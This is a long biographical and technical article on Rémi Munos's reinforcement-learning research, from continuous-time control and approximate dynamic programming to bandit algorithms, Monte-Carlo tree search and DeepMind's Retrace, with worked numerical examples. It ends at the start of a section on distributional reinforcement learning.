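# Rémi Munos: a career in reinforcement learning, from French research institutes to DeepMind and Meta

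## Doctorate, Carnegie Mellon and École Polytechnique (to 2006)

Rémi Munos is a French researcher in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs learn to act by trial and error. He has worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, École Polytechnique near Paris, the French computer-science institute INRIA in Lille, Google DeepMind in London and Paris, and FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory. In much of his work, he proves mathematically that a learning algorithm arrives at the best behaviour, or proves bounds on how far short of it the algorithm can fall.

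In reinforcement learning, a program observes its current state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule by which it chooses. The value function of a policy gives the total future reward to expect from each state. Later rewards are usually given less weight using a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ².

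Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a charger worth 10 points three steps to its right and a spare battery worth 5 points one step to its left. The task ends when the robot reaches either one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking right is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and walking left is worth 5, so the robot should go right. With γ = 0.5, walking right is worth only 2.5, so it should go left.

In the example, where γ = 0.9, the cell one step to the right has value 9, and 8.1 is 0.9 × 9. This is an instance of the Bellman equation, on which most algorithms rely. It states that under the best policy, the value of any state equals the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the value of the state that follows. Dynamic programming solves this equation, for instance by value iteration, which starts from any guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of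 the equation. Each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

### Education and first posts

According to ActuIA's *Rémi Munos*, a short profile in the French AI trade press, Munos took a DEA (then the French pre-doctoral degree) in cognitive science at EHESS, the School for Advanced Studies in the Social Sciences in Paris, and then defended a doctorate on reinforcement learning in 1997. The profile omits the thesis title, the supervisor and the institution that awarded the doctorate.

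Munos and Bourgine's *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Stochastic Control Problems* (1997) lists Munos at Cemagref, a public research institute for agricultural and environmental engineering, and Paul Bourgine at CREA, a research centre at École Polytechnique. Bourgine may well have supervised Munos's thesis, but their joint paper does not establish this. Munos and Moore's *Barycentric Interpolators for Continuous Space & Time Reinforcement Learning* (1998) lists both researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, with funding from the university and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation.

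Chessprogramming wiki's *Rémi Munos*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of game-playing programs, lists him as associate professor at École Polytechnique's Centre de Mathématiques Appliquées from 2000 to 2006, before he moved to INRIA Lille and its SequeL team. It is the only source for this post. If those dates are right, his stay at Carnegie Mellon fell between 1997 and 2000, though its exact dates and whether the position was formally postdoctoral are unclear.

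### Learning in continuous time

The corridor robot has a handful of states and moves in discrete steps, whereas a car moves continuously and its position and speed can take any value. All four papers from 1996 and 1997 listed in dblp's *Rémi Munos* bibliography deal with problems like the car's, where states and time are continuous.

*A convergent Reinforcement Learning algorithm in the continuous case* (Munos, 1997) showed that the obvious remedy, cutting the space of positions and speeds into cells and running a standard algorithm with each cell as one state, may fail. Q-learning, the best-known method for learning values directly from experience, need not converge on a regular grid. This is mainly because the cells break the Markov property, the assumption that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. Two cars in the same cell can leave it through different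 sides, depending on where in the cell they are, and that depends on how they got there. So to a learner that sees only cells, even a deterministic car behaves erratically, depending on its past path.

Munos's alternative was to start from the exact equation of the continuous problem and approximate that. Let x be the state and u the control (the position of the accelerator, say), and let the state move according to

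dx/dt = f(x, u).

The car collects reward at a rate r(x, u) until it leaves the permitted region, where it receives a final reward. V(x) is the best discounted total that it can obtain from x. Over a short time h, the car collects about r(x, u)h and arrives at x + f(x, u)h, whose value counts for γʰ. Set V(x) equal to the best achievable sum of the two, let h shrink to zero, and the Bellman equation turns into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

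V(x) ln γ + maxᵤ [ r(x, u) + ∇V(x) · f(x, u) ] = 0.

Here ∇V is the slope of the value function in each direction. Because ln γ is negative, the first term is the rate at which discounting reduces value. The bracket adds the rate of incoming reward to the rate at which value rises as the state moves. Under the best control, the first term and the bracket balance. Munos and Bourgine treated the harder case in which random noise also moves the state. The noise adds the term ½ Σ aᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ inside the bracket, where aᵢⱼ describes the strength of the noise and its correlation between directions.

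A computer cannot store V at every point, so they laid a grid of spacing δ over the space and replaced each slope by the difference between neighbouring grid values, divided by δ. After some rearrangement the equation at a grid point ξ reads

V(ξ) = maxᵤ [ γ^τ Σ p(ξ, u, ζ) V(ζ) + τ r(ξ, u) ],

where ζ runs over the neighbouring points, τ is a short travel time, and the weights p sum to 1 and are positive as long as the noise is not too strongly correlated across directions. This has the form of the corridor problem, with random moves. Suppose the state moves three units a second to the right and one unit a second upwards, with no noise. The grid version jumps to the right-hand neighbour with probability 3/4 and to the upper neighbour with probability 1/4, and each jump takes δ/4 seconds. No single jump follows the true path, but the average jump does. Value iteration then solves the grid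 problem, and earlier results in numerical analysis guarantee that its solution tends to the true V as δ goes to zero.

So far this assumes that the dynamics are known, but a learner has to estimate f and the noise from the trajectories it observes. It estimates f from the average displacement per unit of time, and the noise from the scatter around that average. The 1997 theorem covers a learner that does this while updating its grid values. For any tolerance, if the grid is fine enough and learning goes on long enough, the largest error in the learned values falls below that tolerance with probability 1.

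In the proof, each update multiplies the current error by at most 1 − kδ, for some positive constant k, and adds a term that comes from the imperfect model. On a finer grid each jump covers less time, so the reduction in error weakens in proportion to δ. Munos and Bourgine showed that the added term shrinks faster than δ, so the reduction outweighs it on a fine enough grid. The theorem requires noise in every direction, smooth dynamics, and a learner that keeps trying every control at every grid point. It gives no rate of convergence, and the paper contains no experiment.

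Another difficulty is that the true value function often has kinks, where the best action switches abruptly and the slope does not exist. If the equation only has to hold almost everywhere, it has infinitely many solutions. A simpler problem shows how this happens. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 must be zero at both ends and have slope +1 or −1 wherever it has a slope. The distance to the nearer end meets these conditions, but so do infinitely many saw-tooth functions. Munos (2000), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning in the Continuous Case*, pointed out that a program that adjusts an approximate V by gradient descent until the equation nearly holds may settle on a false solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation and so miss the best control. The theory of partial differential equations offers a remedy, the "viscosity solution", which must meet an extra condition at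 its kinks. In the simpler problem, this condition allows peaks but not valleys, which leaves only the distance function. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation has exactly one viscosity solution, the value function.

The same article generalises the 1997 argument to any learning rule whose updates satisfy the weak form of contraction described above. Such a rule converges to the value function, whether or not the learner builds a model. Munos illustrated the theory on "Car on the Hill", a standard test in which an underpowered car must first roll backwards to gather speed.

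### Refining the grid where it matters

Grids quickly become too large as variables are added. With 50 points per variable, two variables need 2,500 grid points and six need more than 15 billion. At Carnegie Mellon, Munos and Andrew Moore worked on reducing the number of points by letting the resolution vary.

The 1998 paper provides the theoretical justification. Its barycentric interpolators estimate V between grid points by a weighted average. In two dimensions, a point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, and its estimated value is the average of the corner values with the same weights. In d dimensions this takes d + 1 values, while interpolation in a rectangular box takes 2ᵈ, so a problem with six variables needs 7 values instead of 64. Munos and Moore proved that learning with such interpolators converges to the true value function for deterministic problems,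 even when the interpolated function jumps at the border between cells. Such jumps occur where a large cell meets several small ones, so the proof covers grids that are coarse in some places and fine in others.

It also determines how accurate a learned model needs to be. The predicted next position may be off by an amount proportional to δ², so halving the grid spacing requires a model four times as accurate. Collecting more data than the current grid can use is wasteful.

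In papers that dblp dates to between 1999 and 2002, Munos and Moore studied where to place fine cells, starting from a coarse partition and splitting cells step by step. The simplest criteria apply to one cell at a time and split it if the value or the best action changes a lot between its corners. But a cell can meet these criteria and have no bearing on any decision the controller will make, so they introduced two measures that extend beyond the individual cell. Influence measures how much a change at one state alters the values of other states. Variance measures how widely the long-term reward from a state can differ from its expected value in the random-jump version of the problem. A criterion built on these can add cells where an error would spread to other parts of the space. They compared the criteria on several control tasks by plotting the number of cells against how close the resulting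 policy was to the optimum.

At École Polytechnique, Munos also tried a method that does not use a value function. In his 2006 article on policy gradients in continuous time, he adjusted a policy's parameters directly in the direction that raises the reward. Computing that direction exactly requires knowing the dynamics. Munos had the policy choose actions at random at short intervals so that he could estimate the gradient from observable quantities, and he proved that the estimate converges to the true gradient as the intervals shrink.

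### How errors build up

Convergence theorems of this kind describe a limit in which the approximation becomes perfect, which never happens in a problem with many variables. Instead, one picks a family of functions, such as weighted sums of a few features or neural networks, none of which matches V exactly. Approximate dynamic programming then runs value iteration with a small error at every pass, and the practical question is how much these errors worsen the final policy.

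The classical answer is a worst-case bound. Suppose that each pass commits an error of at most ε at every state. After many passes, the policy that acts greedily on the computed values (choosing in each state the action that looks best) falls short of the optimal value, at any state, by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)².

It is the product of two factors. Each pass multiplies the old error by γ and adds at most ε, so the values can end up wrong by as much as ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). A greedy policy based on values that are wrong by e can lose up to 2γe/(1 − γ), because it may choose slightly wrongly at every step. For γ = 0.99, the factors are 100 and 198, so the loss can be up to 19,800 times ε.

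A number that large makes the guarantee nearly useless. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. With an error of 0.01 per pass, the bound on the loss is 198, about twice the largest possible loss. The bound rules something out only if errors stay below about 0.005 at every state.

Munos challenged the "at every state" condition in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003). He observed that the known results had limited practical application, since methods such as linear regression choose the function with the smallest average squared error and do not control the largest error. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and improving the policy, and its worst-case bound has the same constant. Munos derived bounds in terms of the average squared error instead. In *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling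 Based Fitted Value Iteration* (2005), Szepesvári and Munos called good accuracy over the whole state space "both unrealistic and unnecessary".

To measure error on average one needs weights. Let μ be a probability distribution over states, typically the one from which the training states come, and define the size of an error function g as (∫ |g(x)|ᵖ dμ(x))^(1/p). With p = 2 this is the root-mean-square error. If ε now stands for the largest such average error in any pass, the bound on the average loss becomes

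2γ C^(1/p) ε / (1 − γ)².

The factor 19,800 remains, and the new term is C, the concentrability coefficient, which compares where the system can go with where the training states lie. For each number of steps m, c(m) is the largest ratio, over all states and choices of policies, of the probability that the system is in a given state after m steps to the weight that μ gives that state. C is a discounted average of c(m) over all m.

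If an approximation over a million equally weighted states is exact everywhere except at one state, where it is wrong by 1, its largest error is 1 and the classical bound is 19,800. Its root-mean-square error is 0.001. If the dynamics scatter the system evenly over all states whatever it does, C equals 1 and the new bound is 19.8, which is informative when the best possible total is 100. If some policy can drive the system into the one bad state and keep it there, C can reach a million, and its square root, 1,000, raises the bound back to 19,800. When the error is spread evenly over all the states, the new bound can be worse than the old one.

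The average-case analysis separates two things that the old bound combined, the quality of the fit and the match between training data and future behaviour. It doesn't make any problem easier, but it gives a designer a reason to collect data wherever a plausible policy might lead. Its weak point is C, which is hard to compute. C is also infinite when a policy can steer a continuous system exactly to one point, as in many of the deterministic problems of the thesis years, and the bound then gives no guarantee. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) reduced this dependence. Its loss bound uses the expected square of the ratio between the two distributions, so a few badly covered states weaken the guarantee less if the system rarely visits them.

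The 2003 analysis and a companion on value iteration in 2005 required a known model of the system. With Csaba Szepesvári, Munos replaced the model with a simulator from which the program can only draw samples. Their algorithm, fitted value iteration, draws N states from μ and, for each state and action, M random next states with their rewards. It uses these samples to estimate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at each of the N states. It then fits a function from the chosen family to the N estimates, and repeats the procedure K times.

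The 2005 conference paper grew into "Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration", published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2008. Its bounds hold with high probability after a finite number of samples, whereas the older theorems applied only in the limit. The loss has three parts. Sampling error falls as N and M grow, but more slowly for a more flexible function family, which can fit the noise in the samples. The effect of the initial guess fades as K grows. More computing does not reduce the third part, the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest distance between the Bellman update of a function in the family and the family member nearest to that update. The average-case bound multiplies this distance by 2γC^(1/p)/(1 − γ)².

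A larger family does not necessarily reduce that last term. Each added function may help represent the updates of the others, but the family must then represent that function's update too.

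## INRIA Lille and the SequeL team (2006 to the move to DeepMind)

In 2006 Munos joined INRIA's research centre in Lille. His earlier bounds for fitted value iteration assumed that the training states were given. A program that gathers its own data must also choose what to try next, and some of its trials will turn out badly. Much of his work in Lille concerns how many such trials a program needs.

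### Post and team

According to the undated speaker's biography for his Oxford talk *Hierarchical bandits for decision making and planning*, Munos received his doctorate in cognitive science from EHESS, was a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon from 1998 to 2000, and started at École Polytechnique as an assistant professor. In Lille he was a senior researcher in the SequeL team (for "sequential learning"). The jury page of Geist (2009), *Optimisation des chaînes de production dans l'industrie sidérurgique*, a doctoral thesis that Munos reviewed, lists his formal rank as *directeur de recherche* (research director). By November 2014 he held the first-class grade, DR1, according to the project slides of Lazaric (2014), *Extraction and Transfer of Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning*.

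CRIStAL, the Lille computer science laboratory, describes SequeL as a group of about two dozen people who studied sequential decisions under uncertainty, from the foundations of learning to online advertising. Sources differ on who led it. Philippe Preux, a computer science professor in Lille, lists himself as head from April 2006 to October 2020, when the team Scool succeeded SequeL. According to VideoLectures' profile of Michal Valko, a younger colleague, Preux and Munos led the team together. Preux was probably the formal head, since he gives exact dates for the job, and Munos probably shared the scientific direction.

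### Bandits and optimism

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward lost by not playing the best arm from the start. Each pull of an arm whose average is Δ below the best adds Δ to the expected regret.

A player who always pulls the arm with the best record so far may abandon the best arm after a few unlucky pulls. The optimistic rule avoids this by computing, for each arm, the highest average that is still plausible given the data, and pulling the arm for which this figure is highest. Either the arm is good, or the pull supplies evidence that it is not. In UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, the plausible maximum for rewards between 0 and 1 is the arm's observed average plus

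√(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of times the player has pulled that arm.

In *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Munos (2014) gives a short proof that this works, using a slightly smaller bonus. Suppose every arm's true average lies within one bonus of its observed average, as it does with high probability. A bad arm can then be chosen only while twice its bonus is at least Δ. For UCB1 this means n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ². With a gap of 0.1, the player pulls the bad arm at most about 11,000 times in the first million rounds, and this limit grows only logarithmically.

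UCB1's bonus ignores how much an arm's rewards vary. An arm that always pays between 0.49 and 0.51 gets the same bonus as one that pays either 0 or 1. Auer and his co-authors had also tried a rule that used the observed variance, and it did better in nearly all their experiments, but they had no proof for it. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, supplied a variant with a proof, UCB-V. For rewards between 0 and 1 and the standard setting of one tuning constant, its bonus is

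√(2ζV ln t / n) + 3ζ ln t / n,

where V is the arm's observed variance and ζ controls the amount of exploration. The first term shrinks when the arm is steady. The second allows for error in the variance estimate itself, and it falls faster as n grows.

After 10,000 rounds, an arm with variance 0.01 that the player has pulled 1,000 times gets a bonus of 0.136 from UCB1. UCB-V with ζ = 1 gives it about 0.041, of which 0.014 comes from the variance term, so the player can rule the arm out much sooner. The explicit regret bound in the 2007 paper uses ζ = 1.2, which raises the bonus to 0.048. After only ten pulls, UCB-V's bonus would be larger than UCB1's, at 2.9 against 1.4, because ten rewards are too few to estimate a variance reliably.

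Over T rounds, each bad arm adds at most about (8/Δ) ln T to UCB1's expected regret and 10(σ²/Δ + 2) ln T to UCB-V's, where Δ is the gap between the arm's mean reward and the best arm's, and σ² is the arm's true variance. For σ² = 0.01 and a gap of 0.01, the factors multiplying ln T are 800 for UCB1 and 30 for UCB-V. For the same variance and a gap of 0.5, they are 16 and about 20, so UCB-V's guarantee is no better when the bad arms are easy to spot.

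Audibert (2010) reports in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* that UCB-V's regret can grow as a power of T on some problems when the algorithm explores less than the theory requires (ζ below 1). The 2002 rule that lacked a proof has a similar weakness. Its regret can grow at least as fast as T^(1/7) when the best arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and the others always give slightly less than ½.

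The 2007 paper also examined how far regret can exceed its average, with unexpected results. After an unlucky start, the player returns to the best arm only when its bonus has grown enough, and the bonus grows with ln t. Recovering from s unlucky pulls can therefore take a number of rounds exponential in s. The probability of s unlucky pulls also falls exponentially in s, which largely offsets this effect, so the chance that the player is still neglecting the best arm at round T falls only as a power of T. In Audibert's simulations, one arm paid 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other always paid 0.495. Most runs had moderate regret, but a thick tail of runs had far more. UCB1 has the same problem. In the journal version, *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (2009), Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári warned that such algorithms "might not be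 suitable for a risk-averse decision maker".

A player who knows T in advance can replace ln t with ln T, with suitable constants, and so do most of the exploring early. The probability that the regret exceeds a fixed multiple of ln T then falls to order 1/T. Audibert conjectured that no algorithm can achieve this without knowing T.

With Yizao Wang and Audibert, Munos also studied problems with more arms than the player has time to try, such as choosing among countless driving routes. They assumed that a new arm's chance of being within δ of the best is roughly δ^β. For β = 1, their rule tries on the order of √T arms in T rounds, or about 100 arms in 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Its regret also grows roughly as √T, and they proved that no algorithm can beat that rate by more than logarithmic factors. The rule explores each arm much less than UCB1 does, because with so many arms, finding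 one good arm is enough.

UCB-V remains in use. *A Comparative Analysis on the Performance of Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms* (2026) compares it with other such algorithms for use in adaptive neural networks, and *UCB-min* (2026) builds on it for problems in which some arms' rewards vary much more than others'.

### The Go program MoGo

Go has too many possible continuations for a program to examine them all, and programmers had struggled to write a formula for evaluating an unfinished position. Monte-Carlo programs instead play many random games from a position to the end and count the wins. UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006, selects which continuations to try in those games by treating every position in the search tree as a bandit whose arms are the legal moves.

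In each simulation, the program starts at the current position and goes down the tree. At every position it chooses the move with the highest UCB1 index, where t is the number of visits to that position and n is the number of visits to the position the move leads to. When it leaves the stored part of the tree, it finishes the game with random moves and then updates the averages along the path. Moves that do well receive more simulations, so the tree grows deepest where play looks promising.

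*Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go*, a 2006 report by Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang, Munos and Olivier Teytaud, describes MoGo as the first Go program to use UCT. MoGo began with Wang's internship at INRIA and École Polytechnique with the other three, according to computer-go.info. The report describes the program as top-level on 9×9 and 13×13 boards, which are smaller than the standard 19×19.

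UCT was only part of the reason. In their *MoGo* slides, Gelly, Wang and colleagues argue that uniformly random play cannot be the best way to finish a simulated game, since sequences of moves matter in Go. If a stone is under attack and both sides play elsewhere at random, the result is a poor guide to who was winning. MoGo therefore used small local patterns to choose more sensible moves in its simulations. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly credit this change with significantly improving MoGo's play. The free program GNU Go later included an approximation of MoGo's early move patterns as a built-in option.

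### How badly tree search can fail

UCB1's bonus rests on a theorem that assumes all rewards come from the same distribution. The results at a position in a search tree violate this assumption because the choice of later moves changes as the search learns. The average plus the bonus can then fall below the position's true value, and the search may neglect a winning line for a very long time. Coquelin and Munos constructed such a case in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007). Orseau and Munos corrected an oversight in the 2007 proof in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) and extended the result to the search rule of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

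The bad case is a chain of D decisions, each between stopping and continuing. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Only continuing all D times gives a reward of 1. With D = 10, the search receives 0.9 for stopping at once, then 0.8, 0.7 and steadily less, with no indication that continuing to the end gives 1.

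Consider the simulation that first reaches the reward of 1. At every decision along the way, continuing must have had the higher index, although every reward the search had seen beyond that point was at least 1/D below the reward for stopping. The bonus for continuing must therefore have been at least 1/D. If the search has visited a position M times and the next position along the chain m times, this requires

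√(2 ln M / m) ≥ 1/D, and so M ≥ exp(m / 2D²).

Once m is well above D², each step back towards the start requires exponentially more visits. The 2007 proof went wrong near the end of the chain, where m is too small for this. For that part, Orseau and Munos used the weaker fact that the number of visits at least doubles with each step back. After about 3 log₂ D + 3 steps, the count is large enough for the exponential increase to apply. For D = 32, this leaves a tower of 14 nested exponentials, while a program that tried every path would need 2³², or about four billion, attempts.

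AlphaGo's rule uses a different bonus, proportional to √M / (m + 1), which explores more and lowers the bound from a tower of exponentials to a double exponential. For D = 32 and a typical constant, the bound is still 2^524,288 simulations. The proof gives both moves equal prior weight and uses plain averages of past rewards, whereas AlphaGo uses trained neural networks for guidance, and a network that favoured continuing could shorten the search. The bound also doesn't apply to a program that never revisits finished lines. Strong moves in Go presumably give some sign of their worth before the end of the game, whereas the chain is designed to give none. Still, the result means that the success of tree search in games doesn't guarantee that it will work on a new problem.

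Coquelin and Munos proposed several safer rules in 2007. One makes the bonus grow exponentially with the remaining depth, which makes it a true upper bound. The search then samples almost evenly for a long time, even when the tree is easy. Another rule assumes that neighbouring endpoints have similar rewards, which lets the search safely discard whole branches. Munos built much of his later work in Lille on this smoothness assumption.

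### Optimising an unknown function

An engineer who wants the best setting of a machine, when each test takes an hour, needs to find the maximum of an unknown function f with as few evaluations as possible. Munos's approach divides the range of settings into cells, evaluates f at the centre of each cell, and keeps splitting the promising ones. If f differs from its value at the centre by at most δ(h) within any cell produced by h successive splits, the value at the centre plus δ(h) is an upper bound on f in that cell. The optimistic rule splits the cell with the highest bound.

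In practice δ is rarely known. The 2014 monograph covers this case with Simultaneous Optimistic Optimisation (SOO), which needs only the values of f:

1. Start with the whole range as one cell and evaluate f at its centre.
2. Go through the cell sizes from largest to smallest. At each size, find the unsplit cell with the highest value at its centre.
3. Split that cell if its value is at least as high as that of every cell already split in this sweep. With a split into three equal parts, the middle part keeps the old centre, so only two new evaluations are necessary.
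4. Begin another sweep. When the budget runs out, return the best point found.

A cap on successive splits keeps the search from following one tiny region too far. The cap rises slowly with the number of evaluations.

Suppose the best large cell has value 0.7, the best medium cell 0.9 and the best small cell 0.8. If the new cells do not change this order, the sweep splits the large and medium cells and skips the small one. Larger cells leave more room for f to rise above its value at the centre, so the small cell cannot have a higher upper bound than the medium one, however smooth f is. The large cell could still contain the maximum if f varies steeply. SOO splits every cell that might have the highest upper bound for some degree of smoothness. Because it does not know how smooth f is, it needs extra evaluations, with up to one split for each cell size in every sweep.

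According to the monograph, the efficiency of these methods depends on how many near-optimal points surround the maximum. When the local smoothness is known, the rate of convergence can be independent of the number of variables. In some cases, adaptive methods do almost as well without knowing the smoothness. The monograph also covers noisy evaluations, where each cell becomes an arm of a bandit and a single evaluation is not enough to determine its value. It applies the same principle to planning a sequence of actions. Munos wrote that the empirical success of tree search in Go was the starting point for the programme.

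### Colleagues and students

Several colleagues extended the bandit work to other goals. In *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2011), Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues including Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Munos used optimism to estimate every arm's average reward accurately, so noisier arms receive more pulls even if their rewards are low. In 2014, Munos published regret bounds with Daniil Ryabko, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer for "restless" bandits, whose arms keep changing while the player pulls others. Michal Valko joined the team after a doctorate in 2011 and worked on learning with very little human feedback. He later became one of Munos's most frequent co-authors.

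Sébastien Bubeck, a doctoral student of Munos, studied bandit problems in which only the final choice matters. In *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008), written with Munos and Gilles Stoltz, the player makes a number of trials whose rewards don't count, then recommends one arm. With many arms, UCB-style exploration can beat dividing the trials equally, because it soon concentrates on the better arms. Bubeck, Audibert and Munos returned to best-arm identification in a 2010 conference paper.

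Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, another doctoral student, worked with Munos and Stoltz on bandit rules that compare whole reward distributions rather than only their averages and variances. Maillard later shared an artificial-intelligence chair in Lille with Preux. CRIStAL also lists Munos and Alessandro Lazaric as supervisors of Marta Soare's thesis, defended in December 2015.

### The reported Microsoft stay, honours and publications

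Some accounts place Munos at Microsoft Research New England in 2013 and 2014, but his published affiliations from those years do not confirm this. Munos (2013), *Numerical exploration-exploitation trade-off for large-scale function optimization*, a lecture recorded in September 2013, lists his affiliation as SequeL, and the 2014 monograph lists it as INRIA Lille. Lazaric's slides from November 2014 still list him as a member of the team. A visit during a leave from INRIA would be consistent with all three sources, but its dates and terms are unconfirmed.

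The biographical entries on ActuIA and the Chessprogramming wiki and the Oxford biography mention no major personal prize, but there are more ordinary signs of Munos's standing. He sat on the programme committee of a 2013 workshop listed by LAL, a French physics laboratory, and on the scientific committee of EPAT 2014, a French school on machine learning. In the acknowledgements of his 2009 thesis, Matthieu Geist called two of its reviewers, Munos and Olivier Sigaud, *cadors* (roughly "top dogs") of reinforcement learning.

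ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists 173 publications by Munos, the latest from 2025. dblp lists 114 preprints and other informal publications, but many of these also appeared in journals or conference proceedings, so the two figures cannot be added together.

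## DeepMind in London and Paris (to 2022)

At DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in January 2014, Munos continued to prove convergence theorems. His new colleagues trained large neural networks and could test an algorithm on dozens of video games.

### The appointment

A footnote in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) confirms that Munos worked on the paper as a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research New England. A second footnote gives his current affiliation as Google DeepMind. The paper first appeared in September 2014, but the second footnote may have been added later. Authors often update such notes, and Lazaric's slides still list Munos in Lille that November. He probably moved around the end of 2014. By June 2016 he was publishing from a Google address.

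His first job title at DeepMind is not on record. Press reports from 2018 call him a senior researcher, and Trea's patent index page *Remi MUNOS* lists him in London. He kept some duties in Lille, including supervising Marta Soare's thesis.

### Retrace: learning from another policy's data

A reinforcement learning program keeps changing its policy, so most of its stored experience comes from earlier policies. DQN, DeepMind's program for learning Atari games from the screen, replays this experience many times because new play is slow to collect. Off-policy learning means learning about a target policy π from data produced by a different behaviour policy μ.

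Old data can give a misleading estimate of an action's value. Suppose an early version of a chess program plays a strong move, blunders five moves later and loses. The loss counts against the strong move, although the current version would not have blundered. One remedy is to look only one step ahead. Let Q(x, a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state x and following the policy π afterwards. The program moves Q(x, a) towards the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times its current estimate of π's value from the next state. The later blunder then has no direct effect, but each update carries information about a reward back only one step.

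Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, wrote several compromises between these extremes as a single formula. The surprise at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γ E_π Q(xₜ₊₁, ·) − Q(xₜ, aₜ),

where E_π averages the estimates at the next state using π's action probabilities. The program then changes Q(x₀, a₀) by

δ₀ + γ c₁ δ₁ + γ² c₁c₂ δ₂ + …

The weights c₁, c₂ and so on control how much of each later surprise counts towards the first action. Setting them all to zero gives the one-step method.

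The standard choice is the importance weight c = π/μ, the probability of the chosen action under π divided by its probability under μ. This gives the correct estimate on average, but the product of the weights over many steps varies wildly. Suppose every state has two actions, and μ chooses each with probability 0.5 while π chooses the first with probability 0.9. The weight is then 1.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second. Over 20 steps, the product is about 0.00004 if each action is chosen ten times, and about 127,000 if the first action is chosen every time. Under μ, the latter happens about once in a million attempts, so the estimate is nearly always far too small and very occasionally enormous.

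Two earlier alternatives avoid the explosion, but each has a drawback. One uses a constant weight λ between 0 and 1, and its guarantee holds only if the policies are close. In the example, with γ = 0.99, λ would have to be below about 0.013, which makes it almost the one-step method. The other, tree-backup, uses λπ and is safe for any pair of policies, but it discards information even when no correction is necessary. If π and μ both choose evenly between two actions, it shrinks the fifth later surprise to 1/32 of its size, even with λ = 1.

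Retrace, the algorithm that Munos and his co-authors proposed, uses

c = λ · min(1, π/μ).

The weight never exceeds 1, so the product cannot explode. When the two policies agree, the ratio is 1 and no information is lost except through λ. When μ takes an action that π would rarely take, the weight is small and the later surprises barely count.

This example uses the same policies, with λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and a starting value of 5 for Q(x₀, a₀). The first action earns nothing and leads to a state where both actions currently have value 6, so the first surprise is 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4. The program then takes the action that π usually takes, receives 10, and the episode ends, so the second surprise is 10 − 6 = 4. Retrace cuts the weight from 1.8 to 1 and changes Q by 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 × 4 = 4. The new value is 9, which equals the discounted reward. With the full importance weight, it would be 11.88, more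 than the program received. If the 10 had come from the action that π rarely takes, the weight would be 0.2 and Q would rise only to 6.12. These figures apply the whole correction at once, but a practical learner applies a fraction of it each time.

The convergence proof covers any weights c between 0 and π/μ. The error after an expected update is then a weighted sum of the old errors, with non-negative coefficients that total at most γ. Larger values of c make this total smaller. If the 0.9 and 0.5 probabilities apply in every state, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the error is guaranteed to fall tenfold after about 92 passes with Retrace, 115 with tree-backup and 229 with the one-step method.

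The theory also covers a target policy that becomes steadily greedier during learning. Q then converges to the values of the best policy, even if the behaviour policy never becomes greedy. Munos and colleagues believed this was the first such result for a method that learns from multi-step returns. It also established that Watkins's Q(λ), an algorithm from 1989, converges. The version of the result for learning from individual trajectories needs a technical condition linking the two policies, which common exploration rules satisfy. Munos and colleagues left open whether the condition could be removed.

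They tested Retrace on 60 Atari games with a DQN-style program that replayed short sequences instead of single steps. Retrace scored best on 30 games and tree-backup on 15, and both learned much faster than the one-step method early on. Retrace requires knowing or estimating how likely the old policy was to choose each recorded action.

Munos was third author of DeepMind's *IMPALA* (2018), which used similar truncated weights to learn from many machines playing in parallel. *Agent57* (2020) described the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. The program combined Retrace with a transformation that compresses large values.

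### Predicting the whole distribution of reward

Q is the average long-term reward of an action, so an action that always gives a reward of 5 has the same Q as one that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, although their consequences are very different. At Carnegie Mellon, Munos had used the variance of long-term reward to decide where to refine a grid. At DeepMind, he worked with Marc Bellemare and Will Dabney on learning the whole probability distribution of that reward instead of only its average.

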